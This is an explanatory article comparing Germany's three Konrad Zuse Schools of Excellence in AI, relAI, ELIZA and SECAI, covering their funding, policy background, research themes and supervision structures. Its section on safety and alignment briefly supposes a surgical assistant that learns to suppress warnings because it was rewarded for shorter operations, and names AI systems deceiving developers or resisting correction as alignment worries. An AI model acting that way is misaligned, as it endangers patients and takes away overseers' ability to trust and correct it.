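# relAI, ELIZA and SECAI: Germany's three Konrad Zuse Schools of Excellence in Artificial Intelligence compared

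## The Konrad Zuse Schools programme and Germany's AI strategy

The Konrad Zuse Schools of Excellence in Artificial Intelligence are three German graduate schools that train master's students and doctoral researchers in artificial intelligence (AI). They are named after the German computer pioneer Konrad Zuse. The Federal Ministry of Research, Technology and Space (BMFTR) funds the schools, and the German Academic Exchange Service (DAAD), an association of German universities and their student bodies, runs the programme. Funding began in July 2022 and will end by December 2027.

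relAI, the school for reliable AI, belongs jointly to the Technical University of Munich (TUM) and Ludwig-Maximilians-Universität München (LMU), and its researchers study how to make AI systems safe, secure, private and responsible. ELIZA, the school for learning and intelligent systems, links machine-learning researchers in seven cities, with TU Darmstadt as coordinator. SECAI, the school for embedded composite AI, joins TU Dresden and Leipzig University, where researchers combine AI methods that usually stay apart and build them into chips and medical devices.

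### What a Zuse School is

A Zuse School supplements the degree programmes of existing universities. Its students enrol at one of the participating universities for a master's degree or a doctorate and take their final examinations there. The school offers them funding, joint courses, summer schools, company visits and a mentor. The DAAD set out this design in its 2021 call for applications, *Konrad Zuse Schools of Excellence in Artificial Intelligence 2022-2027*. Each school brings together fellows from several universities, non-university research institutes and company research departments to supervise and mentor the students. The DAAD wanted company fellows in particular so that young researchers would see careers outside academia.

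The DAAD presented continuous support as the programme's special feature. According to its *Context and programme objectives*, a student can enter at master's level on a scholarship and, if their work is excellent, move on to a paid doctoral post. The DAAD also allowed each school to admit students and doctoral candidates without funding from the school, up to the number it funds directly, so a school's membership can be twice the number of people it funds.

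The DAAD refused to cover some costs, including basic equipment and time on mainframe computers. It expected the host institutions to provide offices, laboratories and video conferencing, and the schools also have to rely on their hosts for large-scale computing.

### From the ministry to the universities

The BMFTR, which was called the Federal Ministry of Education and Research (BMBF) when the programme began, funds the schools through the DAAD. The DAAD makes a grant to one lead university per school: TUM for relAI, TU Darmstadt for ELIZA and TU Dresden for SECAI. The lead university may pass part of the grant on to German partners. The schools receive time-limited project funding, separate from the DAAD's institutional funding, which comes from the Federal Foreign Office.

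Germany's constitution partly explains this arrangement. Higher education is mainly the responsibility of the federal states (Länder), and the federal government can support it only within constitutional limits. The government repeated this point in *Verankerung von KI-Kompetenzen in der Hochschulbildung und Konsequenzen des Programmendes* (2025), an answer to parliament published by the Deutscher Bundestag. However, the BMFTR and the host states jointly fund six AI competence centres without a time limit, five of them based directly at universities, while the Zuse Schools have never had such permanent funding.

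The DAAD opened the call in mid-2021 with about €25 million on offer, according to its *Konrad Zuse Schools for AI talent made in Germany*. Consortia had until 22 October to submit an outline, and the DAAD planned to invite five to seven of them to write a full application by 15 March 2022. It appointed a committee of university researchers, people from institutions such as the Max Planck Society, and representatives of the Stifterverband, who spoke for companies. Kooperation international's *More international AI specialists for Germany* reports that eighteen consortia sent an expression of interest and six went on to a full proposal. Three of the six won, an overall success rate of one in six.

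The DAAD announced the winners on 18 May 2022 in a press release, *Konrad Zuse Schools* (2022), and put the ministry's contribution at €24 million. An even split would give each school €8 million, or an average of about €1.45 million a year over the five and a half years from July 2022 to December 2027. The DAAD did not announce how much each school would receive, and it planned for spending to rise as the schools filled up.

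DAAD's *More talented AI specialists for Germany* gives the better-known, higher figure of up to €3 million a year for each school "in the medium term". The call sets ceilings of €600,000 for 2022, €1.7 million for 2023, €2.5 million for 2024 and €3 million for each of the three years after that. A school that drew the maximum every year would receive €13.8 million, and three such schools would cost €41.4 million, far more than the ministry had promised. The budget does not seem to have grown since. The government's December 2025 answer, *Strategien und Maßnahmen der Bundesregierung zur Nutzung künstlicher Intelligenz in Forschung* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2025), still puts the whole programme at about €25 million for 2021 to 2027. Taken together, the schools must therefore be receiving well below their ceilings, so "up to €3 million" is a poor guide to their size.

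### What the DAAD wanted from the schools

The call sorts the programme's goals into three layers. The top layer holds what the DAAD calls impacts, the long-term changes to which the programme should contribute:

- a sharper profile for the participating universities in research-based AI teaching;
- enough researchers and expertise to meet demand in the German AI sector;
- closer ties between academia and industry, across disciplines and cities, with more transfer of knowledge between them;
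- better higher education and research through international exchange, and a Germany that appeals to AI scientists abroad;
- more weight for AI in research, teaching, industry and society.

Below these come five outcomes, which are the programme objectives proper. DAAD's *Projektbeschreibung (Stufe 2)*, the form for the second round, numbers them:

1. The schools have a national and international name for cutting-edge research.
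2. Students and doctoral candidates have successfully finished their training.
3. Graduates have the skills, in their subject and beyond it, to take up AI jobs in academia and industry.
4. Research networks in AI are in place, with partners in Germany and abroad.
5. The schools have worked out concepts for their own sustainability.

Every school had to work towards all five, though not to the same extent. The outputs, which form the bottom layer, are visibility, new study and research programmes, research results that reach the public, a full range of supervision and networking, and firm links between the sites.

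The programme's stated aim is to attract the best AI talent to Germany and keep it there. Bettina Stark-Watzinger, the minister at the time of the selection, wanted the best minds to be "trained here and stay here". Yet none of the five outcomes concerns whether anyone stays. A graduate who finishes a doctorate in Munich and takes a job in California counts fully towards the second and third outcomes. The second impact mentions demand in Germany, but impacts are contributions to a long-term trend, and a single school can hardly fail to make one. The fifth outcome is also modest, since it requires a concept for continuing but not the money to do so.

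Keeping people in the country does turn up among the selection criteria, of which the DAAD named four groups. The first was the fit between the project and the programme's goals. The second was the quality of the school's concept, which had to include an innovative AI topic with a long life ahead of it, proven fellows from different disciplines and fellows from company research departments. The third and longest group tested whether the cooperation would work in practice. Applicants had to explain:

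- how the school would differ from existing graduate programmes or absorb them;
- how teaching would work across several sites;
- how they would recruit students and match them with supervisors;
- how people in different cities would come to feel part of one school.

They also had to admit a first cohort in the winter semester of 2022/23, only months after the decision. The fourth group covered lasting results, and the DAAD required a plan for keeping young AI talent in German academia and industry. Each winning school must therefore have submitted one, even though the programme's objectives include no test of retention.

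The DAAD largely left the choice of success indicators to the applicants. Each consortium had to propose measurable indicators that met the SMART criteria (usually specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and time-bound), with the help of a catalogue in an annex. Monitoring was to run from the first day, and the DAAD reserved a later evaluation of the whole model for itself. The one firm number about students in the call is that people from abroad should make up at least 50% of those funded, both overall and within the scholarships and the doctoral posts taken separately, because the main aim was to win foreign talent. The DAAD's German text of the call uses the term *Bildungsausländer*, which normally means foreign students who earned their university entrance qualification outside Germany. This group is narrower than all students with foreign citizenship, so the two measures can give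 different shares for the same school.

The target measures only recruitment, so a school could meet it every year even if none of its graduates stayed in Germany.

In line with the programme's goals, the grant covers salaries, scholarships, course development, marketing, language classes, conference travel and fees for fellows who take on extra teaching. Foreign scholarship holders can receive money for travel to Germany and trips home, and scholarships can include extra support for a spouse or children. Because the grant provides full financing, the funded project cannot also use outside money, including from companies, though companies can lend a school their researchers as mentors.

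### The AI strategy of 2018 and the 2020 update

The goals of the call come from national policy. The German federal cabinet adopted the *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2018) on 15 November 2018, with about €3 billion for the years to 2025. The government wanted to make Germany and Europe a leading centre for AI, to ensure that AI serves the good of society, and to embed the technology in society through law, ethics and public debate.

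The strategy aimed at "attracting and holding on to the best talents in AI" and at considerably expanding training. It promised at least 100 additional professorships and a programme for junior researchers. The programme was to help German AI experts return from abroad and to offer good working conditions to outstanding international doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers. The government acknowledged that companies can often pay much better than publicly funded institutions, and hoped to compensate with career prospects, including periods of work in industry.

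The same document repeatedly uses the phrase "AI made in Germany", which the government wanted to turn into a quality mark known around the world. Its argument was partly commercial. It reasoned that people will use AI only if they trust it, and will trust it only if they can see how a system reaches its decisions and if their data are safe. Companies that meet high standards of data protection may therefore gain an advantage abroad. For these reasons, the government prioritised research on transparent and explainable systems, better resistance to attacks, and techniques for making personal data anonymous. It also prioritised hardware, arguing that reliable control over AI requires control over critical chips as well as software, so Germany needed people who could design the two together.

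The German Federal Government (2020) wrote more urgently about talent when it updated the strategy two years later, putting training, attracting and retaining AI specialists first in its list of aims. It cited a survey in which 30% of the German businesses using AI had AI vacancies in 2019. Those businesses filled 47% of the positions as planned and another 11% late or with someone other than their preferred candidate, while 43% stayed empty. It also cited, in a footnote, a 2019 talent report that found a net outflow of AI experts with doctorates. The government raised planned AI spending from €3 billion to €5 billion by 2025.

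The Zuse Schools first appear in this update, though not yet under that name. The chapter on "minds" contains a plan for a dedicated DAAD programme for master's students and doctoral candidates, to attract young international researchers to selected courses. The DAAD published its call about half a year later. The update also widened the trademark to "AI Made in Europe", whose hallmark was to be responsible development, but kept the German label for a planned award.

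The schools' €25 million is equal to about half a percent of the €5 billion, although the two sums cover different years. In the government's recruitment effort, the schools cover the junior level, while the Alexander von Humboldt Professorship in AI brings leading researchers to Germany from abroad. According to the December 2025 answer in the Deutscher Bundestag, the government has planned some €92 million for the professorships for 2020 to 2031, and universities filled 20 of these chairs between 2020 and 2024.

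The schools were designed to serve the strategy's aims on talent, but their connection to its aims on trustworthy AI is less direct. Neither the goals nor the selection criteria in the 2021 call mention trustworthiness or reliability. The DAAD opened the programme to every discipline connected with AI, and the call mentions ethics only in its introduction, as one of the issues that AI raises. The winning consortia introduced the subject of trustworthy AI themselves. relAI's theme is the closest match to the strategy's chapter on explainable and secure systems, while SECAI's work on chips and medicine fits the passages on hardware and health care, and ELIZA's European network fits the updated strategy's aim of promoting AI research across Europe. The DAAD now describes the strategy under which the schools are funded as focused on trustworthiness, ethical standards and European values. This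 is a fair description of the programme's policy background, but it would overstate what all three schools were required to deliver.

### The High-Tech Agenda of 2025

The High-Tech Agenda for Germany, which the cabinet adopted on 30 July 2025, has since taken over as the main policy framework. It carries forward the objectives of the AI strategy, according to Plattform Lernende Systeme, an expert network of academia, business and civil society. But the emphasis has moved towards the economy. The headline aim for AI is to generate 10% of German economic output with AI by 2030, according to a BMFTR leaflet (2026). Research in Germany, a marketing initiative for which the DAAD acts as publisher, lists four AI goals: more value creation, better AI capacities, a strong position in next-generation AI, and wider use in health care.

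The DAAD has adjusted its description of the schools to match the High-Tech Agenda. Its online presentation, *Konrad Zuse Schools of Excellence in Artificial Intelligence*, describes the programme as based on the AI strategy and says that it "feeds into" the agenda. The benefits it lists for Germany now include transfer to industry in medicine and start-ups, access to AI capacities "from algorithms and tools to chips", and a stronger place in global competition. These correspond closely to the agenda's four goals. Knowledge transfer was already among the aims of 2021, but start-ups, chips and medicine were not, and the DAAD chose the schools three years before the agenda existed. The link is best read as a new label for work that the schools, especially SECAI, had already begun.

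The agenda's official website, Hightech Agenda Deutschland, lists nine "levers" meant to support the new technologies. The schools fit more naturally under the fifth, which is attracting skilled labour and talent. In line with this, a July 2026 leaflet from Research in Germany presents the Zuse Schools as funding for the next generation of talent. When members of parliament asked in late 2025 how Germany recruits AI researchers from abroad, the government said the schools' long-term purpose was to train the people German AI needs, keep them in the country, and attract others from abroad. The DAAD had described their purpose in much the same way in 2021.

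## What each school means by its theme: reliable AI, machine learning, embedded composite AI

The three winning consortia chose themes of different kinds. relAI's theme, reliability, is a property that AI systems should have. ELIZA's, machine learning, is a method for making them, and SECAI's, embedded composite AI, is an approach to building them from the algorithm down to the chip. The themes therefore overlap. A program that learns to recognise tumours could be a project at any of the schools, but researchers at each would study different things about it.

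### relAI and the four aspects of reliability

relAI divides reliability into four aspects, which the DAAD's *Zuse School relAI* describes roughly as follows:

- Safety means designing AI tools so that they do not cause harm or danger.
- Security means making AI systems resilient enough to withstand attacks and information leaks.
- Privacy means keeping data protected and confidential.
- Responsibility means building social norms and ethical principles into AI systems.

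Safety and security are easy to confuse. A delivery robot that runs into a pedestrian is unsafe, even if nobody has tampered with it. It is insecure if a hacker can take it over, whether or not it has ever hurt anyone. Security and privacy overlap more, since a leak of patient records is a failure of both. Responsibility is the least precisely defined of the four, because people disagree about which norms a system should follow and the definition does not specify them.

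relAI has one research area for mathematical and algorithmic foundations and three for applications: medicine and healthcare, robotics and interacting systems, and algorithmic decision-making. All four areas cover safety, security, privacy and responsibility, according to TUM (2023).

The foundations include work that looks far from any application. A TUM chair's page, *Konrad Zuse School of Excellence in reliable AI*, lists risk-aware optimisation as a relAI topic, which means choosing actions by considering bad outcomes as well as the average one. It also lists diffusion models for control (generative models that turn random noise into a plan of action) and operator representations of dynamical systems, which describe mathematically how a system changes over time. Other work concerns models that indicate how uncertain their predictions are. *probly* (2026) describes a software library for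 this kind of machine learning. The Zuse Schools programme supports Yusuf Sale, who worked on the library.

relAI has since added a field called "Learning & Instruction". Enkelejda Kasneci of TUM introduced it at the school's symposium on 24 November 2025, as TUM's *relAI Symposium 2025* reports. It covers intelligent tutoring systems, digital learning assistants and feedback that adapts to the learner. The DAAD's *Welcome to ... the Konrad Zuse Schools of Excellence in Artificial Intelligence* still describes the field as in preparation, so it is too early to expect much research from it.

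A paper on unemployment shows how broadly relAI's researchers interpret the theme. Public agencies increasingly use predictions to decide whom to help first. In *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025) asked when an agency would do better to improve its prediction model and when to see more people. Their acknowledgements name the Zuse Schools programme but not a specific school. However, Fischer-Abaigar and Kern work at LMU, which belongs to relAI but to neither of the other schools. Perdomo has also told the DAAD that working with a relAI researcher led to a prize-winning paper, very probably this one.

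In their model, an agency wants to find the worst-off share β of a population but can screen only a share α. It ranks people by their predicted outcome and screens those who seem worst off. The value V of the system is the share of the worst-off whom the agency finds. The agency can raise V by increasing α, or by improving the model, whose quality the authors measure by R², the share of the variation in outcomes that it explains. They compare these options with a "prediction-access ratio":

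PAR = [V(α + Δα, β, R²) − V(α, β, R²)] / [V(α, β, R² + ΔR²) − V(α, β, R²)]

If the ratio is 2, the extra capacity adds twice as much value as the better model and is worth buying if it costs less than twice as much. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues proved that, if outcomes and errors are normally distributed, the ratio for small steps of equal size is at least 1 across a wide range of ordinary conditions. These include models that explain between 15% and 85% of the variation, provided the target group makes up 3% to 50% of the population and the agency can screen no more people than it wants to find. Better prediction has its largest effect when the model explains almost nothing, or when it is nearly perfect and capacity matches need.

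They then tested the idea on German administrative records covering 274,515 jobseekers. They trained a model on periods of unemployment that began in 2010 and 2011 and tested it on those that began in 2015. It explained 15% of the variation in how long people stayed unemployed, which is typical for predictions of this kind. If an agency could screen 10% of jobseekers, the model would find 28% of those who would be out of work for more than a year, and if it could screen 25%, the model would find 56%. To find at least three quarters of them, the agency would have to screen about 40% of all jobseekers. Using a far simpler model, small enough to print on one sheet of paper, reduced the system's value by only 1% to 8%.

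The ratio leaves out cost, so the case for adding capacity is weaker if interviews are expensive. When the paper makes a step in capacity four times as expensive as a step in prediction, improving the model is the better choice in more situations, though adding capacity is still better where it is very scarce. The paper also assumes that screening someone who turns out not to need help does no harm. Even so, an agency can use the paper's method to check whether a more accurate model would help the people it is meant for. That check is closer to relAI's "responsibility" than to the technical soundness of the model.

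### ELIZA and machine learning

In machine learning, programmers give an algorithm many examples instead of writing the rule that turns an input into an output. The algorithm adjusts the numbers inside a model until the model's outputs fit the examples. According to the DAAD's *Zuse School ELIZA*, ELIZA aims to identify what such systems can already do and how researchers can develop them further.

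The DAAD lists four areas of research and training for ELIZA. One is the foundations of machine learning, including computer vision, language processing and robot learning. Another is machine-learning systems, which uses software engineering and computer systems to scale the methods up for large applications, for instance in industry. The other two are applications in autonomous systems, such as self-driving cars, and in other sciences, from the life sciences to physics.

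The DAAD's separate page on ELIZA gives a different list, which puts applications in other sciences under autonomous systems and has "resilience and science communication" as the fourth area. This area covers support for students through difficult phases of their work and in presenting their results. Since that is not a branch of machine learning, the list with four research areas is the better guide to ELIZA's theme.

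Machine learning is a very broad theme. It underlies most current AI, including much of what relAI and SECAI do, and ELIZA places few limits on what its researchers use it for. Stephan Günnemann, relAI's spokesperson, therefore expected overlaps with ELIZA from the start. ELIZA differs from the other schools more in its network of machine-learning researchers, which it takes from ELLIS, than in its subject.

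Mohamed Afham, a master's student whom the DAAD presents as one of ELIZA's talents, works on computer vision and procedure planning. Afham wants robots to learn to turn what they see into a sensible sequence of actions, as a person does when looking at ingredients and utensils on a table. In the usual form of the task, a model receives an image of the starting situation and another of the goal, and must produce the steps in between. This is harder than naming the objects in a picture, because the model must also learn which steps depend on others. An egg has to be cracked before it is fried, but the pan can be heated before or after the cracking. The DAAD's portrait describes the project's aim and possible uses but gives no results.

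ELIZA's fellows also work on vision for autonomous systems. Daniel Cremers, a fellow in Munich, won a best paper award with the junior researchers Malaz Tamim and Johannes Meier at a workshop of CVPR 2026, a leading computer-vision conference. According to the Munich Center for Machine Learning (MCML), their subject was multi-view 3D object detection, in which a system combines several images of a scene to locate the objects around it. The award suggests good work in one of ELIZA's core areas, but it is weak evidence about the school's own contribution, since ELIZA does not necessarily fund its fellows' research.

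### SECAI: composite methods, embedded in hardware

In SECAI's theme, "composite" means combining statistical and symbolic methods, and "embedded" means linking AI with microelectronics and smart medical devices, according to the Max Planck Institute for Mathematics in the Sciences (2022), one of the school's partners.

Symbolic AI works with explicit statements and rules of logic. Suppose a program for an industrial plant contains the fact that tank 3 is under pressure and the rule that nobody may open a tank under pressure. The program can deduce that tank 3 must stay shut and show the fact and rule behind this conclusion. A learning system might reach the same answer from thousands of records of past operations, but the reason would be spread over many numbers that are hard for a person to interpret. Researchers call such methods sub-symbolic.

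In the DAAD's *Artificial intelligence is more than just ChatGPT*, Sebastian Rudolph, a professor at TU Dresden who teaches at SECAI, argued for combining symbolic and sub-symbolic methods. He said it is usually possible to prove that a symbolic program will solve a task correctly within a given time, which matters in a power plant, for example. Symbolic methods also use chains of deduction, which make their results easier to explain. Sub-symbolic methods have made impressive progress with language and images, but such guarantees are much harder to obtain for them, and language models sometimes invent facts.

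Rudolph gave this interview in December 2024, and language models have become much better at long chains of reasoning since then. But the argument is mainly about guarantees, and a model that is usually right still has none. A more serious difficulty is that a proof covers only the deduction, not the facts it starts from. If someone enters the wrong pressure for tank 3, the program will reach a dangerous conclusion through valid reasoning. The same can happen when a learned system supplies the facts, as it would in many composite systems, so adding logic to a neural network does not make the whole system provably correct.

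Engineers usually call a computer "embedded" when it is inside a device. SECAI uses the term more widely, and Rudolph included everything from new nanoscale switching elements to mainframes. The choice has much to do with location. TU Dresden's *School of Excellence in Embedded Composite Artificial Intelligence (SECAI)* cites the city's semiconductor industry, and the recent chip shortage as a reminder of how much German industry depends on microelectronics.

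SECAI emphasises digital medicine more than any other application. The DAAD mentions surgical robotic assistants, intelligent pacemakers, and software for personalised drugs and cancer diagnosis. The school's first group of funded researchers included clinical researchers and doctoral students, according to TU Dresden's *Ramping up education and research in artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023).

The SpiNNaker2 chip is the clearest example of the hardware side. *The SpiNNaker2 chip* (Scholze, Partzsch and colleagues, 2026) describes a single chip designed to run both ordinary neural networks and brain-inspired ones while using little energy. An ordinary network usually performs all of its calculations for every input, even if hardly anything has changed. In a spiking neural network, the brain-inspired kind, each artificial neuron adds up incoming signals and sends a pulse only when the total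 passes a threshold, so the network computes little when few signals arrive.

SpiNNaker2 has 152 small processor cores, each with its own memory and circuits that speed up common calculations. The cores exchange short messages when an event occurs. Each core can also switch between a low-voltage setting and a higher-voltage one that is twice as fast.

The team tested this on hand gestures recorded by an event camera, which registers changes in brightness instead of taking full pictures at fixed intervals. The network had 7,859 neurons and recognised 92% of the gestures from one second of input. The same network reached 94% in ordinary software, using the full recordings of about six seconds. The chip used 1.02 joules for a second of input when all cores ran at the fast setting. Consumption fell by 28% to 0.74 joules when each core switched to the fast setting only if it received many pulses,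 and the chip still processed the input in real time. Leaving every core at the slow setting used the most energy, 2.01 joules, because the calculation took three times as long.

SpiNNaker2 had mixed results against a conventional chip, Nvidia's A100 data-centre processor. On one small network layer, it used about a twentieth of the energy but took nine times as long. On the largest matrix multiplication in the test, it used four times as much energy and took about 720 times as long, mostly because it had to move data to and from external memory. SpiNNaker2 is therefore promising for small networks and for tasks in which little changes from moment to moment, but it is not a general replacement for the processors that run large AI models.

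SECAI deserves only part of the credit for the chip. Scholze and colleagues list SECAI as one of many funders, and the design builds on an older chip, SpiNNaker. Tim Langer, a SECAI doctoral student, is one of the paper's thirty authors and was lead author of an earlier paper on the scheduling software that divides ordinary neural networks among the cores. The chip is also a much better example of "embedded" AI than of "composite" AI. It can combine spiking and conventional neural networks, but both are sub-symbolic, so this is not the combination Rudolph described.

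### An illustration: an AI assistant in the operating theatre

AI support for keyhole surgery illustrates the schools' interests, though it is not a joint project of theirs. A system could follow the operation on video, recognise the instruments and organs, work out which step the surgeon has reached, suggest the next instrument and warn if a blade comes too close to an artery. The DAAD names real-time visual support for surgeons as a possible use of ELIZA's computer vision. It also suggests that SpiNNaker2 could analyse video from the operating theatre and help predict the next instrument.

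At ELIZA, researchers would concentrate on how a model learns to recognise tissue through smoke and blood and to predict the next step from the ones before it. Predicting the next step is a form of the planning problem that Afham studies. They would also have to test whether a model trained on one hospital's videos works in another, where the cameras and surgeons' habits differ.

SECAI's researchers could add explicit medical knowledge. In many operations the surgeon has to clip a blood vessel before cutting it. A composite system could store this as a rule and reject a suggestion to hand over the scissors if it had not detected the clip. They would also try to run the system on a small chip in the operating theatre, with little delay and low power use. Stefanie Speidel, SECAI's deputy director, expects event-based processing to capture critical changes with less computation, but describes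 adaptive systems based on the chip as a long-term goal. Following an operation is much harder than recognising a hand gesture, which took fewer than 8,000 neurons.

Researchers at relAI would look for ways the assistant could fail or cause harm. For safety, they might study whether it stays silent or gives a confident but false suggestion when blood covers the lens. Security would include protecting the video feed from manipulation, and privacy would include keeping patients' recordings confidential. For responsibility, they could examine whether the assistant works equally well for different patient groups and whether the surgeon can easily overrule it.

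These agendas overlap in practice. Building an assistant that can detect its own uncertainty requires better machine learning, so relAI's safety problem is also a problem for ELIZA. The rule about clipping the vessel is part of SECAI's composite method, but its purpose is safety. Speidel also worked on *Sensorium* (2026), open-source software for collecting and curating several kinds of data for surgical AI, which would fit ELIZA's theme just as well as SECAI's.

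All three schools would need a convincing test of the finished system. *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development* (2025), whose many authors include researchers at the National Center for Tumor Diseases in Dresden, warns in its title that present tests of surgical AI are not good enough.

### How relAI's safety compares with AI alignment

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims their developers and users intend. *SURE* (2026), a paper on trustworthy AI, describes it as a research area for matching AI models to human intentions and values. A common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgements of a model's answers to train it further.

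relAI's definition of safety concerns harm, whatever its cause. If the surgical assistant misses an artery because the lens is dirty, that is a safety failure, but nothing is wrong with its aims. If its developers reward it for shortening operations and it learns to hold back warnings that would make the surgeon pause, the failure is one of both safety and alignment. Alignment can also fail without much danger, as when an assistant keeps recommending one manufacturer's instruments although the surgeon asked for a neutral choice. And a system that faithfully helps a malicious user is aligned with that user but unsafe for everyone else.

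relAI's stated topics are mostly outside alignment research, although safety as the school describes it could include a good deal of it. TUM gives robots that do not endanger life as its example of safety, and the topics it lists come largely from control and optimisation. This is close to the traditional work of safety engineers, who try to keep a machine within known limits even when conditions are bad. Research on uncertainty, like that behind *probly*, is also useful for alignment, but a model can report its uncertainty accurately and still pursue the wrong goal.

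The unemployment study comes closer, since Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues ask whether a more accurate model serves the agency's purpose in using it. But the study is not about an AI system that might develop aims of its own, deceive its developers or resist correction, which are central worries in alignment research. The DAAD's and the universities' descriptions of relAI do not mention these problems, or alignment by name. Individual fellows may well work on them, and a handful of projects cannot represent the whole school. Still, relAI's "safety" should not be read as another word for alignment. Its term "responsibility" is closer, because building social norms and ethical principles into a system requires developers to decide what it should aim for and then make sure that it does.

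## Host universities and supervision: one city, two cities, seven cities

relAI's two universities are both in the Munich area. SECAI's are about 100 kilometres apart in Saxony, and ELIZA's fourteen institutions stretch from Berlin to Freiburg, near the Swiss border. Distance matters most for supervision, because the DAAD wanted students to learn from researchers at more than one institution.

Those researchers are the fellows. Besides supervising, they choose the school's topics, develop its courses, look for exceptional students and arrange internships, according to the DAAD's *Information for fellows from science and industry* (2021). A school therefore depends heavily on how many fellows it has and how easily they can meet.

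### relAI in Munich

relAI's directors are Stephan Günnemann of TUM and Gitta Kutyniok of LMU. LMU's *Kick-off relAI* (2022) lists four more professors on the steering committee, two from each university.

The leadership is evenly balanced, but TUM receives the grant and houses the office. This is part of the Munich Data Science Institute (MDSI), a TUM research institute in Garching, just north of the city. Günnemann was also the institute's executive director when the school formally opened, according to TUM (2023). He told the DAAD that this was a major advantage, because the institute could help set up relAI before it had its own staff.

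The DAAD counted 33 academic fellows at relAI in November 2025. Each master's student works with one fellow and a doctoral candidate, and can write the final thesis with a company. Doctoral candidates have a team of fellows and outside partners who advise them on technical questions and personal development. Günnemann said these teams include experts in methods and applications. Someone studying uncertainty in cancer diagnosis, for instance, might have one supervisor from statistics and another from medical imaging.

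The DAAD mentions no minimum number of visits between supervisors. relAI has little need for one because LMU's main site and TUM's Garching campus are on the same underground line, so a student can see both supervisors in one afternoon.

relAI also admits associated doctoral candidates, whose salaries come from other research funds. Their topic must suit the school, and one of their supervisors must already be a fellow. They follow the same curriculum as the funded candidates and receive travel grants. This lets relAI grow without paying more salaries, but it favours people who already work with a fellow.

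relAI relies on partners elsewhere for expertise that Munich lacks. The DAAD lists twelve academic partners abroad, eight of them in the United States, including centres at Stanford, Princeton and New York University. The others include the Alan Turing Institute in London and EPFL in Lausanne. The company partners include Allianz, BMW, Google, Infineon, Munich Re and Siemens. The list does not show how many students have gone to these partners, but some of the links are active. Juan Carlos Perdomo's prize-winning paper with a relAI researcher came out of a research stay.

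### SECAI in Dresden and Leipzig

SECAI's fellows met in Dresden on 12 July 2022, adopted statutes and elected Markus Krötzsch of TU Dresden as director, with Peter Stadler of Leipzig University and Stefanie Speidel of TU Dresden as co-directors. A seven-member steering group handles important decisions, according to the International Center for Computational Logic's *SECAI is Launched at Inaugural Meeting in Dresden* (2022). Four of the group's first members came from Dresden and three from Leipzig, and their subjects ranged from electronics to law.

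Several research centres support the two universities. TU Dresden's *Eine von deutschlandweit drei Schools für Künstliche Intelligenz* (2022) names these:

- the Center for Advancing Electronics Dresden;
- the Centre for Tactile Internet with Human-in-the-Loop, also in Dresden;
- the Else Kröner Fresenius Center for Digital Health in Dresden;
- the Max Planck Institute for Mathematics in the Sciences in Leipzig;
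- ScaDS.AI, a national AI centre in both cities;
- ZIH, TU Dresden's centre for high-performance computing.

ZIH provides time on mainframes, which the DAAD does not pay for. ScaDS.AI supplies many of the people. *SECAI Promotes Young Talents in AI* (2023), a ScaDS.AI news item, lists fifteen of the centre's principal investigators who share responsibility for SECAI's research and teaching. SECAI has therefore added a graduate school to a group of researchers who largely worked together already.

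In July 2022 the school had about 25 researchers from the two universities, according to TU Dresden's *School of Embedded Composite Artificial Intelligence startet zum 1. Juli* (2022). Its foreign partners included King's College London, ENS Paris and TU Wien. Krötzsch spoke of strong industry partners, but the university's announcements from that year do not name any companies.

Applicants for a SECAI doctorate choose from a list of topics, each with planned supervisors, as Krötzsch (2024) explained to fellow researchers in *Six PhD positions in AI at TU Dresden & Leipzig U, Germany*. The topic also decides whether the student works in Dresden or Leipzig. SECAI planned to take the best applicants overall that year and leave some topics unfilled.

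TU Dresden's *Research Associate / PhD Student (m/f/x)*, the advertisement for eight posts starting in September 2025, promises work with team members from both Dresden and Leipzig but does not require a supervisor in each city. A student whose topic needs both a chip designer in Dresden and a bioinformatician in Leipzig may well have supervisors in both, but another student could do almost all of the work in one city.

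Krötzsch said at the launch that exchange between SECAI's two sites "can only work through regular meetings and close contact", and the school set up an event series, SECAI.Connect, for this purpose. The first event dealt with joint doctoral topics. The doctoral researchers also go on a retreat each year. Almost 30 of them attended the four-day retreat in March 2025, according to TU Dresden's *Making AI better together* (2025).

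Unlike the other two schools, SECAI explicitly sets aside money for clinical researchers, typically doctors who do research alongside their work with patients. It planned to fund up to 30 doctoral and clinical researchers at a time and began with thirteen. TU Dresden has not given separate figures for the two groups. A doctor who works in a hospital can tell an engineer whether a proposed device would be useful there, which helps a school that specialises in medical AI. According to Leipzig University's *6 NEW POSITION AT SECAI*, the school also supports affiliated researchers who have other funding, much like relAI's associated places.

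TU Dresden put the DAAD's total grant to SECAI at €13.2 million, which is more than half of the programme's budget. Unless one of these figures is out of date, the three schools do not share the money evenly.

### ELIZA and the ELLIS network

ELIZA started from an existing network, the European Laboratory for Learning and Intelligent Systems (ELLIS). Machine-learning researchers created ELLIS to raise the profile of European AI and build lasting structures for it. Its members work in local groups called units, at universities and research institutes across Europe. According to ELLIS Unit Freiburg's *What is ELIZA?*, ELLIS has 36 units and more than 300 fellows and scholars, all of whom have passed an international peer review.

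ELIZA connects seven of the German units. The DAAD lists fourteen institutions:

| City | Institutions |
|---|---|
| Berlin | TU Berlin; Freie Universität Berlin; Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute |
| Darmstadt | TU Darmstadt |
| Freiburg | University of Freiburg |
| Heidelberg | Heidelberg University; German Cancer Research Center; European Molecular Biology Laboratory |
| Munich | TUM |
| Saarbrücken | Saarland University; Max Planck Institute for Informatics; Max Planck Institute for Software Systems |
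| Tübingen | University of Tübingen; Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems |

Some accounts give thirteen because the DAAD's May 2022 press release, which the research news service idw carried, leaves out TU Berlin. ELLIS's *ELIZA selected to establish a 'Konrad Zuse School of Excellence'* (2022) includes it.

The University of Tübingen's *Konrad Zuse School of Excellence in Learning and Intelligent Systems (ELIZA)* describes the school as intended to remedy ELLIS's lack of lasting network funding and national backing. ELIZA pays for doctoral posts and also supports master's students, whereas ELLIS's own training programme is for doctoral students and postdocs. Students at one site can take certain master's courses at another for credit. ELIZA also funds stays of six to twelve months for ELLIS doctoral students moving between an ELIZA site and a unit abroad, in either direction. ELLIS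 Unit Freiburg calls the funding "sustained", but the grant ends in December 2027.

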